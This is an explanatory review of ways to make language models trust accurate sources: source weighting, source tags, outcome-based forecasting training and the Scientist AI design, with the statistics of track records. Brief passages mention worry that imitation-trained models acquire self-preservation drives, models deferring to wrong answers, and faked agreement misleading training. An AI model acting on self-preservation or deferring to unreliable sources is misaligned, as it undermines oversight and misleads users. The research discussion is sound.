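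The effect also grew with the size of the model and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. This may be partly because the test requires background knowledge. A small model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that the answers about abc don't fit him. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in several other language models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and in an image classifier. The effect was weak in a very small model that they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

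Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. On the test that asks for the name behind an alias, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and this seems to explain the result. News articles vary the order in which they state facts, so a model might learn a newspaper's reliability from some sentences but not others.

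The oddest result is that, when the team asked for the names behind the new aliases, the model did better on definitions with a tag it first saw in the second stage than on definitions with the reliable tag. If the first stage had only taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well with the other two. The team can't explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they trained it on the text of both stages at once. If the same thing happened with real sources, a newspaper with a long and good record would have less influence than a website that started last week, and changing its name would help a bad source even more than it does under weighting.

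### Why a tag might change what a model learns

The explanation that Krasheninnikov and colleagues examine most closely is about gradients. When the model trains on a definition d, its parameters move a small step of size η against the gradient of the loss on d. The effect on the loss for a related question q is approximately

change in ℓ(q) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(d)

The dot product on the right is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and learning the definition then also makes the model better at the question. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition perfectly without getting any better at the question.

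The hypothesis is that the first stage moves the model to parameters where the gradients of reliably tagged definitions align with those of the matching questions more closely than the gradients of unreliably tagged definitions do. Earlier theoretical work found that training on one small batch at a time favours parameters where the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. Aligning the gradients adds little to the loss for the reliable tag, because the definitions agree with the answers, but would raise it for the unreliable tag. When a new definition with the reliable tag appears in the second stage, the update that stores it would then also improve the answers about it.

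The team checked this by measuring the angle between the gradients of definitions and questions about people the model hadn't yet trained on. The angle was smaller for the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also implies that the effect should weaken with larger batches, and it did. But the model's performance on everything else got worse too, so that result is weak evidence. Why the gradients line up remains unclear.

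They also considered whether the model looks up the tag when it answers, and uses the definition only if the tag was the good one. A simple classifier couldn't predict from the model's internal activations which tag an alias had come with, which makes this unlikely. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes both research groups' results more abstractly, as an inference that one source is reliable because that would explain the pattern in the training text. This fits what the models did, but it doesn't explain how they did it or show whether they would do it with a real newspaper.

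### Tags on real web text

Developers have tried tags on real text at much larger scale, mostly to make training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. They counted the loss only on the document. For the last 10% they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. The model needed this last phase, because one trained only on tagged text averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when tested without tags, against 55.7 for ordinary training.

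With the final phase included, the tagged 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so tagging saved a third of the training data. Tagging also did slightly better than selecting the best documents with a quality classifier, which gave 56.0, although the text had already been through the same classifier once.

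The model may not have learned which websites to trust. To test this, the team replaced each website's name with a random string, so that the model could tell which documents came from the same site but not which site it was. The average was again 56.7. When they replaced the names with short descriptions of each document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", it was 56.6.

The random strings don't rule out learned trust, because the tags in the experiment on famous people were also random strings, and the model learned to distinguish them. The topic labels are stronger evidence against it. A label like "Technology leader biography" doesn't indicate who wrote a page or how careful they were, yet it helped almost as much. The gain seems to come mainly from grouping similar documents. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model also learns to favour the more useful groups.

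Later work found the gain less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Full web addresses raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, the averages were nearly the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. They also tried using tags for 90% of training and then removing them, but this brought no improvement over ordinary training, possibly because their data and tests differed from those in earlier work.

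They also tried giving the model a quality score for each page, which is closer to telling it how far to trust the page. Scores with three levels didn't help. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), used scores with at least ten times as many levels. These worked about as well as web addresses, and with either one the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Using both gave no added benefit. The scores measured how educational a page was, so the result doesn't show that accuracy scores would work. But it suggests a way to combine the two proposals, in which the developer computes a track record for each source and prints it in the tag instead of using it as a weight.

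Tags are also used in training large production models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes training text in which every example begins with its content type, language, domain and source. The stated purpose is to make the text easier to predict and speed up training. The report doesn't discuss which sources the model learns to trust.

### When tags do harm

Tags can make a model worse at answering short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) showed this with artificial languages, which let the researchers control all the information in the tags. They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars. Each grammar is defined by five choices between two sets of rules, and a tag can reveal some or all of those choices. Half of the training strings had tags. The researchers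 then gave each model the beginning of an untagged string and counted how often it finished the string grammatically.

| Symbols in the prompt | No tags in training | Tags with three of the five choices | Tags with all five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

When the prompt had only five symbols, the models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely. With longer prompts they caught up, and the models with partial tags did slightly better than those with none. The explanation is that a model without a tag has to guess the grammar from the symbols and then continue the string according to that grammar. A tag identifies the grammar, so a model trained with tags gets plenty of practice at continuing and less at guessing. When the prompt is long, guessing is easy and the lack of practice doesn't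 matter. The worked examples in the tests on web pages may have helped for the same reason.

The same two steps occur with newspapers. When nothing shows where a question comes from, we can think of the model as averaging over the sources that might have written it:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(source | question) × P(answer | question, source)

Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the next bridge will be late when the question has the Herald's tag, and a 20% chance when it has the Courier's. If the wording of the question leads the model to assign a probability of 0.3 to the Herald as the source and 0.7 to the Courier, its answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. The 0.3 depends on how the two papers write and how often they write about bridges, not on which paper has been right. A model that only imitates its sources will therefore give a poor answer, however well it has learned to tell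 them apart. In their Scientist AI proposal, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to separate belief from imitation by rewriting documents as statements of who claimed what.

A developer could get round the problem by putting the Herald's tag in front of every question. Gao and colleagues showed that this kind of steering works to some extent. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, their tagged model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 after the address of a trivia site and 53.6 after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. But the developer has to know which site to name. If two newspapers both look respectable, the developer must find out which has the better record, and tags were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

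### How current models use what they know about sources

Even a model that has learned which sources are reliable may fail to use that knowledge. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial they asked a model for a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or off by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites varied widely in popularity and reliability, based on a measure that combines several sets of outside ratings.

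A model that took reliability into account would change its answer more when a more reliable site disagreed with it, but the models barely did this. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When the researchers compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion, the more reliable site caused the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time.

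The researchers then had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside ratings, so they contained some information about the sites' reliability. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but its correlation with the outside ratings rose only to 0.089. Some of the 0.46 may come from models giving a site a lower rating because its figure looked wrong, since they probably received the figure before rating the site. Either way, the models estimate reliability only moderately well and only partly use their estimates.

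Larger and newer models were better at recognising which figures would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sources. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The study compared finished models and didn't vary their training, so we can't infer from it what tags would have changed. It shows that a developer can't assume a model that can estimate a source's reliability will act on that estimate. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar gap. It gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one, but none kept it out of their summaries entirely.

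A model that is told a source's exact accuracy doesn't need to estimate it, but small models respond weakly even to that information. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of about two billion parameters on four-option multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a suggestion from a predictor of stated accuracy r. If the predictor picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs, then by Bayes' rule its suggestion should change the log-odds of the suggested option by ln(3r / (1 − r)). This change is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of pure guessing, and negative below that.

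Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore raise the log-odds by 5.89. It raised them by only 1.46 in one model and 0.40 in the other, so the models made little use of the stated accuracy. Both moved towards the suggested option even when told that the predictor was never right, which should have ruled that option out. They could respond to evidence against an option, because they became less likely to choose one when a professor said it was *not* the answer.

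The team chose small models because the method needs hundreds of answers to each question, and other models behave differently. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models gave in to a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Between the lowest and highest stated reliability, the rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to the stated reliability. There may also be better ways to present a source's record than a single percentage. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Zhou and colleagues found that models can adjust their trust after seeing the history of their exchanges with other models. For printed scores to work as tags, the developer will probably have to train the model to use them.

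### Agreement is not accuracy

The main weakness of tags is that the model learns which source agrees with the rest of its training text, and that source may be wrong. In both experiments with invented sources, the researchers defined a reliable source as one that matched the other documents. This was harmless because they had written those documents themselves, but on the web the other documents can be wrong.

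Suppose that in 2021 and 2022, forty websites repeat the ministry's promise that the bridge will open on time, and that in 2024 only ten report that it has finally opened. The Courier's article agrees with the forty and the Herald's with the ten, so a model that learns trust from agreement will learn from this story to believe the Courier. If the Herald had instead been right about an election, thousands of later articles would have reported the result, and the model would have learned to believe the Herald. Tags should therefore work best for claims whose outcomes receive a lot of coverage. They should work less well when the claim gets more coverage than the outcome, as when a company announces a new coating and nobody reports that it failed.

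Agreement also favours sources that avoid risky claims. A news agency that reports each bridge opening the day after it happens will agree with almost everything written later. A model could learn to trust the agency's tag and then extend that trust to its occasional forecasts, even though the agency has no track record in forecasting. A scorer can avoid this by scoring forecasts separately from factual reports. A model could learn the same distinction, but a source tag doesn't show whether a statement was made before or after the event, though a date label might.

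Popular sources also have an advantage, because other sites copy them. The models in the study of 132 news sites responded more to popularity than to reliability, as one would expect if they had learned which sources to trust from agreement between sources. The researchers suspect that the models use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness. Both correlations were very small, though, so this is weak evidence.

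Agreement is also easier to fake than a track record, because a source's owner only needs to publish supporting text on enough other websites. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model in the same way, even if nobody intends it. Errors that many sources share are the hardest case, because each source that repeats them makes the others look more reliable.

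As a possible remedy, the same researchers mention producing text known to be accurate and training on it as a reliable source. For newspapers, the developer could write out the outcomes of thousands of resolved claims, such as "The bridge opened in May 2024", and include them in training many times alongside the tagged archives. These statements would replace the questions and answers about famous people, and the articles on open questions would replace the new definitions. The model would then learn which tags agree with the outcomes, and nobody would have to choose a formula for the weights. But somebody would still have to collect the claims and check how each one turned out, which is most of the scorer's work. The outcomes would also have to be numerous enough to outweigh everything else on the web that bears on the same claims, and the experiments so far don't show how many that would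 take.

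## The case for changing the training target instead of the source weights

A model trained with source weights or source tags still learns to predict how a document continues. Some researchers would instead keep the mix of sources the same and train the model to state the probability that a claim is true. They would score that probability against what happened or what somebody measured.

In the bridge example, an ordinary model learns how often newspapers wrote that the bridge would open before the end of 2022. A model with the new task would read what the newspapers had written by March 2021 and estimate the probability that the bridge would open by that deadline, say 30%. Training would then compare this estimate with the outcome, which was that the bridge was still closed when 2023 began, and adjust the model.

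One version of this idea further trains an existing model using forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Another, called Scientist AI, would train a new model from scratch on records of who claimed what. The forecasting teams want better forecasters, and the Scientist AI team mainly wants a safer kind of AI. None of them argue against source weighting or compare their methods with it. But a developer who has paid to find out how thousands of claims turned out must decide how to use the results, and training on them directly is the obvious alternative to computing weights.

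### Why the score rewards an honest probability

The method only works if the model gets its best score by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. Suppose that, given everything known in March 2021, the chance of the bridge opening in time is q, and the model reports p. Its Brier penalty is (1 − p)² if the bridge opens in time and p² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

E(p) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

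and its derivative is

dE/dp = −2q(1 − p) + 2(1 − q)p = 2(p − q)

The derivative is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest at p = q. If q is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a model that outputs 70%, 0.25 for one that outputs 90%, and 0.30 for one that outputs 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Some scores that look reasonable don't have the property. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between p and the outcome. If the model's actual probability is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Training on that score would teach the model to report 0% or 100% for every claim.

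The log score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is the same formula as the pretraining loss. Pretraining therefore already rewards honest probabilities, but only for the next word. The new target applies the same formula to the outcome instead.

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives a 1% chance to something that then happens, its penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the log penalty rises to 6.9.

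### Training on resolved forecasts

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, made training questions out of dated news. They used only articles published up to a cutoff date to generate yes-or-no questions about events that later news should settle. A separate language model then read the later news and decided what had happened. The team discarded any question the model couldn't settle with high confidence. This left 5,120 training questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, and 500 test questions with later cutoffs.

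The model being trained was Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For each question, it was given only articles from before the cutoff. All the training events were settled after the model's pretraining data ended, so it shouldn't have been able to reproduce the answers from that data, although keeping later information out is difficult.

For each question, the model wrote four chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will open before the end of 2022, and the four answers are 80%, 60%, 40% and 10%. The bridge doesn't open, so the log-score rewards are −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.11, with an average of −0.79. Training makes the two chains with above-average rewards more likely and the other two less likely. On this question it favours 10%, even if 40% was the wiser answer at the time. But over thousands of questions, some events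 with similar evidence happen and others don't, and the training updates balance out only when the model's probabilities match how often such events happen.

The team tested the trained model on the 500 generated questions and on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability.

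| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times larger, on both sets of questions.

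However, the untrained model was hardly better than answering 50% to everything, which gets a Brier score of 0.25, and on the log score it was slightly worse. Much of the gain may also have come from correcting overconfidence. If a group of forecasts is on average 22 percentage points too high or too low, moving them all by 22 points lowers their mean squared error by 0.22², or about 0.05. That kind of correction, fitted after the outcomes were known, would have taken the untrained model from 0.247 to about 0.20 without any new insight into the events. Training reached 0.179, so it seems to have taught the model something more, but probably less than the 27% improvement suggests.

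Turtel and colleagues gave their model its articles, whereas Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to find its own. They took 2,113 training questions and 265 test questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and kept only questions on which the market price implied a chance of between 10% and 90%. The model had up to ten turns to search the web, read pages and look up financial data. Filters were meant to remove anything published after the cutoff. The model's reward was one minus the Brier penalty. Giving no answer earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 it could always get by saying 50%.

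The trained model scored 0.254 on the 265 test questions (lower is better), compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. Three other commercial models scored 0.019 to 0.032 worse than the trained model. The 0.002 difference between the first two is too small to show which is better. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25, and much worse than the market's prices, which scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where the market was least sure, the trained model's lead over Opus grew to 0.007, but its score of 0.274 was even further behind a constant 50%.

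These scores mean that the models were still overconfident. When a calibrated forecaster says p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Training helped, reducing calibration error by 31%, from 0.185 to 0.128. After training, the model also answered nearly every question, up from 79%, and made fewer searches.

One of the published examples shows how a forecast can score well for poor reasons. The question, with a cutoff in June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The trained model gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, so it received a low penalty of 0.04. Yet its notes treated the 2024 US election as still to come. The model had apparently relied on the sensible rule that diplomatic breakthroughs are rare, and the score didn't reflect that its information was two years out of date.

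Outcome training could in principle teach a model which sources to trust, because believing careless articles leads to worse forecasts and training should gradually discourage it. Afifi and colleagues say their method allows a model to learn how far to trust each search result. But they report only scores, calibration and numbers of searches, which don't show whether the model came to prefer sources with better records.

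### Where AI forecasters stand

The best human forecasters were still ahead of AI in the main public comparisons up to mid-2026. In four consecutive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Metaculus had a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes. The professionals won each time, though in one quarter the margin could have been chance. In May 2026 they were ahead of every individual model on the site's running leaderboard.

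ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar order. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model. Language models had pushed the typical member of the public from second place to 22nd in a year. If the trend continued in a straight line, AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. A similar projection for the Metaculus professionals gives June 2027. Developers have released stronger models since these comparisons, so the gap is probably smaller now.

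The two outcome-trained models are difficult to place on this scale because their scores come from different questions, and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids ranking systems across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers had found large gaps in what those papers disclosed.

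### Scientist AI and claims with their sources attached

The forecasting projects start with a model already trained on the newspapers' claims, whereas Scientist AI would change how the model learns from them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an AI that explains the world and has no goals of its own. They worry that models trained to imitate or please people will pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They want to use the system's predictions partly to check whether other AIs' actions are dangerous, so its probabilities have to be accurate. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

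The central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor might return 0.05.

Before training, a program would turn all the text into two kinds of record, a step LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, results of computer calculations and proven theorems would become factual statements. Nearly everything else would become a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. The Courier's false prediction would become a true record, "The Courier reported in March 2021 that the bridge would open before the end of 2022".

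Repeated false claims should then do less damage. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. Each copy would push an ordinary model towards repeating the claim, but in the converted data it would only add information about the people who make it.

The model treats the truth of the claim as a latent variable, which it never observes but infers because it helps explain what the model does observe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second component, the Explainer, which suggests possible causes for each record. For the Courier's report, one suggestion must be that the bridge really will open before the end of 2022. The Predictor gives that statement a probability, which affects how well it predicts the Courier's report and related records.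 Training can therefore adjust the probability even though no record states whether the statement is true.

Bengio and colleagues note that the author, venue and date in each record would let the system weigh sources by their reliability, so nobody sets a weight for the Courier by hand. They don't give a calculation, but Bayes' rule shows how it could work in a simple case. Suppose the model treats every newspaper as either careful, and right 80% of the time, or careless, and right half the time, and initially gives the two equal probability. Factual records then settle ten claims from each paper. The Herald was right on nine and the Courier on five.

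The Herald's record has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.0268 if the newspaper is careful and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 if it is careless, so there is a 96% chance that it is careful. For the Courier, the figures are 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ = 0.00010 and 0.00098, so the chance is only 10%. If the Herald now makes a claim that had even odds beforehand, the probability that the claim is true is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 79%. For the same claim, the probability would be 53% if it came from the Courier and 65% if it came from a newspaper with no record.

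The starting assumptions provide the shrinkage here, because a short record moves the probabilities less than a long one. A richer model could also learn that the Courier is more accurate about football than about bridges, or that forty papers copied one news agency. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust also estimated facts and the accuracy of websites together, but only for simple statements such as a person's nationality. Scientist AI would extend this approach to anything that people can state in words, and its factual records would provide some fixed points that don't depend on a vote among sources.

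The approach also avoids a weakness of source tags, because the Predictor answers a question about the bridge itself and doesn't have to infer what kind of document the question comes from.

But the Predictor might learn the wrong meaning of "true". Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the records would be communication acts, and the model could learn to treat "the coating halves corrosion" as meaning "respectable engineers say that it does". Bengio and colleagues raise this problem and reply that one fact can explain many reports in different languages and contexts, and that a distorted meaning would fit the whole collection less well. This is persuasive for the bridge, whose opening left traces in timetables, traffic counts and photographs. It is less persuasive for a coating that nobody tested again, because the truth of the claim and the engineers' belief in it would explain much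 the same documents, so training would do little to separate the two meanings.

The conversion is also a large unsolved task. The 2026 paper lists what it must achieve but gives no finished method. A language model missed about a third of the predictions in the 2021 essay on AI, and a program would have to do similar work on much of the internet. Mistakes in attribution would distort the inferred reliability of sources, just as they would track records.

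### What the theory establishes

The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper compares the Predictor with an ideal reasoner, which starts with a prior (initial probabilities for every possible explanation of the world) and updates it correctly on all the data. The ideal reasoner's answers are the Bayesian posterior. The paper requires a training score that only the posterior minimises, just as the expected Brier penalty is lowest at q. It then assumes that, with enough training, the gap between the Predictor and the posterior shrinks towards zero on nearly all the questions users ask.

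Bengio and colleagues prove from this assumption that unjustified confidence becomes rare. For a tolerance of 0.1, a failure is a question on which the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The share of such questions goes to zero as training continues. The proof is short because every failure requires a gap of more than 0.05, and gaps of that size are already assumed to disappear. The proof therefore applies only to networks that meet the assumption, and getting a real network to meet it is the hard part.

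The wider argument also assumes that some explanation in the model's range is correct, that the data will become informative enough to find it, that past causes will continue to operate, and that the Predictor understands statements as people intend them. Even then, the posterior can be wrong when data are scarce or the prior is bad. The theory doesn't establish how much data or computing power would be enough, so it can't show that, with the same resources, Scientist AI would be more accurate than an ordinary model trained on weighted sources.

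Under the paper's main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small enough for the bound to be useful, but acknowledges that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. The theorem doesn't address whether the system would judge newspapers correctly.

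The paper contains no experiments, and none of the research LawZero listed on its website in late November 2026 trained the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work is under way and that the team is evaluating the components one at a time. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The full design doesn't start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on converted data could provide early evidence. The same experiment could test, with fairly few resources, whether a model infers the reliability of invented newspapers from their records, which is the part of the design that competes with source weighting.

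### Few outcomes, late outcomes

Those who favour weighting can reply that outcomes cover few topics and arrive late, while pretraining text shapes what a model learns about everything else. The forecasting projects support the first point. Afifi and colleagues used training questions that were 40% about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency and finance, and all of them closed within 90 days of the cutoff. Turtel and colleagues used questions about politics, economics and company news, with answers due within days or weeks. Neither set was designed to include questions that take decades to settle, such as whether a coating halves corrosion over twenty years.

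However, track records have much the same gap, because they contain only resolved claims. Weighting helps with the coating only if a newspaper that was right about other things is more likely to be right about this, and outcome training helps only if learning to forecast elections also makes a model better at judging coatings. The improvement on the Metaculus questions shows that the skill carries over to questions written by other people, but those questions probably had similar subjects and time spans to the ones in training.

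The argument from lateness is stronger. A model can practise forecasting only on events whose outcomes are absent from its training data, which usually means events after its pretraining cutoff. Turtel and colleagues used cutoffs from a seven-month period. A scorer can use a fifty-year archive, because software trained on text that gives the result of a 1980 election can still be used to grade old claims about it, provided it grades them fairly. Weighting can therefore draw on far more outcomes, including those that take years to become known. Outcome training could use these older outcomes only if the developer first trained a model on text from before the events.

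Pretraining seems to supply most of a model's forecasting ability. In the first year of Metaculus's tournaments, the choice of underlying model made more difference than anything people built around it. Outcome training may also affect a model's use of evidence more than its stored knowledge. Afifi and colleagues cite a study by Jeen and colleagues in which outcome training raised a model's forecasting score by 7 points with research notes and by 3 without them. If a user asks about the coating and gives the model nothing to read, the answer will still depend mainly on what the model learned in pretraining.

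None of this shows that source weights would improve those beliefs, because better models also differ in size, methods and many other ways besides their mix of sources. Outcome training at least has measured gains, so it is the safer choice for a developer who mainly wants better forecasts about next month's news. The case for weighting is stronger for the old and unresolved articles in the archive, where the main alternative would be Scientist AI, if anyone gets it to work.

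A developer could also use both source weights and outcome training, because the weights act during pretraining and outcome training comes afterwards. Forecasting questions could help to set the weights. The developer would train several small models that differ only in how strongly the weights favour accurate sources, give them the same questions about later events, and keep the strength that produces the best Brier score. The questions would have to cover events after the period used to compute the weights. A good share of them should also be about subjects other than politics and finance. Otherwise the developer might choose weights that favour the newspapers with the best political reporters and apply them to those newspapers' articles on unrelated subjects, such as corrosion.

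## Does a past record predict a source's later accuracy well enough?

Source weighting only works if sources that were accurate before tend to stay accurate. Nobody appears to have checked this for large numbers of newspapers or websites. But for more than fifty years, researchers have studied whether to give some forecasters and experts more weight based on their records. Their results conflict, mostly because the studies differ in how much the forecasters' accuracy varied and how much data there was to measure the differences.

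### The best weights for sources of known accuracy

Suppose several newspapers answer a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the papers err independently. Each has a known probability p of being right. If the true answer is yes, the pattern of answers we see has a probability equal to p for every paper that answered yes, times 1 − p for every paper that answered no. If the true answer is no, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds of yes, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

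ln(odds of yes) = Σ ln(p / (1 − p)) over the papers that answered yes − Σ ln(p / (1 − p)) over the papers that answered no

The answer with more total log-odds weight is therefore more likely to be right, so log-odds are the best weights for such a vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). For example, a paper that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and three papers that are each right 65% of the time have weights of 0.62, or 1.86 together. If the three disagree with the first paper, we should believe the first, though the chance that it is right is only 58%. If a fourth paper with 65% accuracy agreed with the three, we should believe them instead.

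In practice we know only the papers' records. Berend and Kontorovich simulated groups of five experts whose accuracy varied widely. Log-odds computed from the raw records did worse than a cruder weight, the measured accuracy minus one half, until each expert had about 60 past answers. Short records can produce extreme log-odds, and an expert with 10 right out of 10 gets an infinite weight. Log-odds after shrinkage, as in the earlier example of sources A and B, did better than both at every record length. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no other rule does better if the starting record matches how much experts actually differ.

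Independence is the harder assumption to meet. If forty newspapers that are each right 60% of the time all print the same answer, the formula gives odds of 11 million to one that they are right. If they all copied the story from one news agency that is right 60% of the time, the true odds are 1.5 to one.

For numerical forecasts, such as the month in which a bridge will open, there is a standard formula that allows for shared errors. With two unbiased sources, the best weight for source 1 is

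w = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of their errors and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which measures how far they err together. Let the variances be 1 and 2. The better source gets 67% of the weight if the errors are independent, 81% if they have a correlation of about 0.5, and all of it if the correlation reaches 0.71. By then the worse source adds nothing that the better one hasn't already supplied.

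With more than two sources, the formula also divides the weight among near-copies. If three papers are equally accurate but two of them have errors with a correlation of 0.9, those two get 26% of the weight each and the third gets 49%. However, nobody could estimate a covariance for each of the 500 billion pairs among a million websites, so a developer would have to find groups of sites that copy one another and treat each group roughly as one source.

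### How many resolved claims a record needs

Suppose the Herald is really right 70% of the time and the Courier 60%, and we have n resolved claims from each. The standard error of the difference between their measured accuracies is

√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n) = √(0.45 / n)

The true gap of 0.10 equals two standard errors when n is 4 × 0.45 / 0.01, or 180 claims from each paper. Even then, the measured gap will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. With only 20 claims each, the Courier would do at least as well as the Herald in about 31% of cases. Smaller gaps require many more claims, with 40 each needed to separate 80% from 60% but about 750 each to separate 65% from 60%.

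Judging probability forecasts takes a long record too. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. On events with even odds, that error worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 on average, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest among mathematicians at the University of York by a margin of 0.002, and says the win was probably luck.

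A newspaper's record is usually less informative than its length suggests. At 180 claims per score, scoring ten topics separately would take 1,800 claims, and splitting each topic into forecasts, factual reports and scientific findings would take 5,400. Errors also cluster, because one bad poll can lead to fifty wrong forecasts about the same election. If 180 claims fall into groups of ten, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the claims give about as much information as 180 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 64, independent claims.

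A source's staff also changes. If the Courier makes 30 scorable claims a year about construction, it needs six years to reach 180. If 15% of its staff leave each year, only 38% of the original staff will remain by then. Giving recent claims more weight helps, but it reduces the effective amount of data. With the weights that Eldifrawi and colleagues used, the 180 claims count as about 120.

Nobody appears to have counted the websites with long enough records. CrediBench maps about 50 million domains, so even if 50,000 qualified, that would be one in a thousand. Many would be large news sites and journals, so the qualifying sites' share of the text would be much greater.

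Among so many sources, some will have excellent records by luck. If each of a million websites was right 60% of the time and had 20 resolved claims, about 3,600 would have at least 18 right. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) similarly argues that the winner of a forecasting contest with 100 questions could easily be only the 100th or 200th best forecaster.

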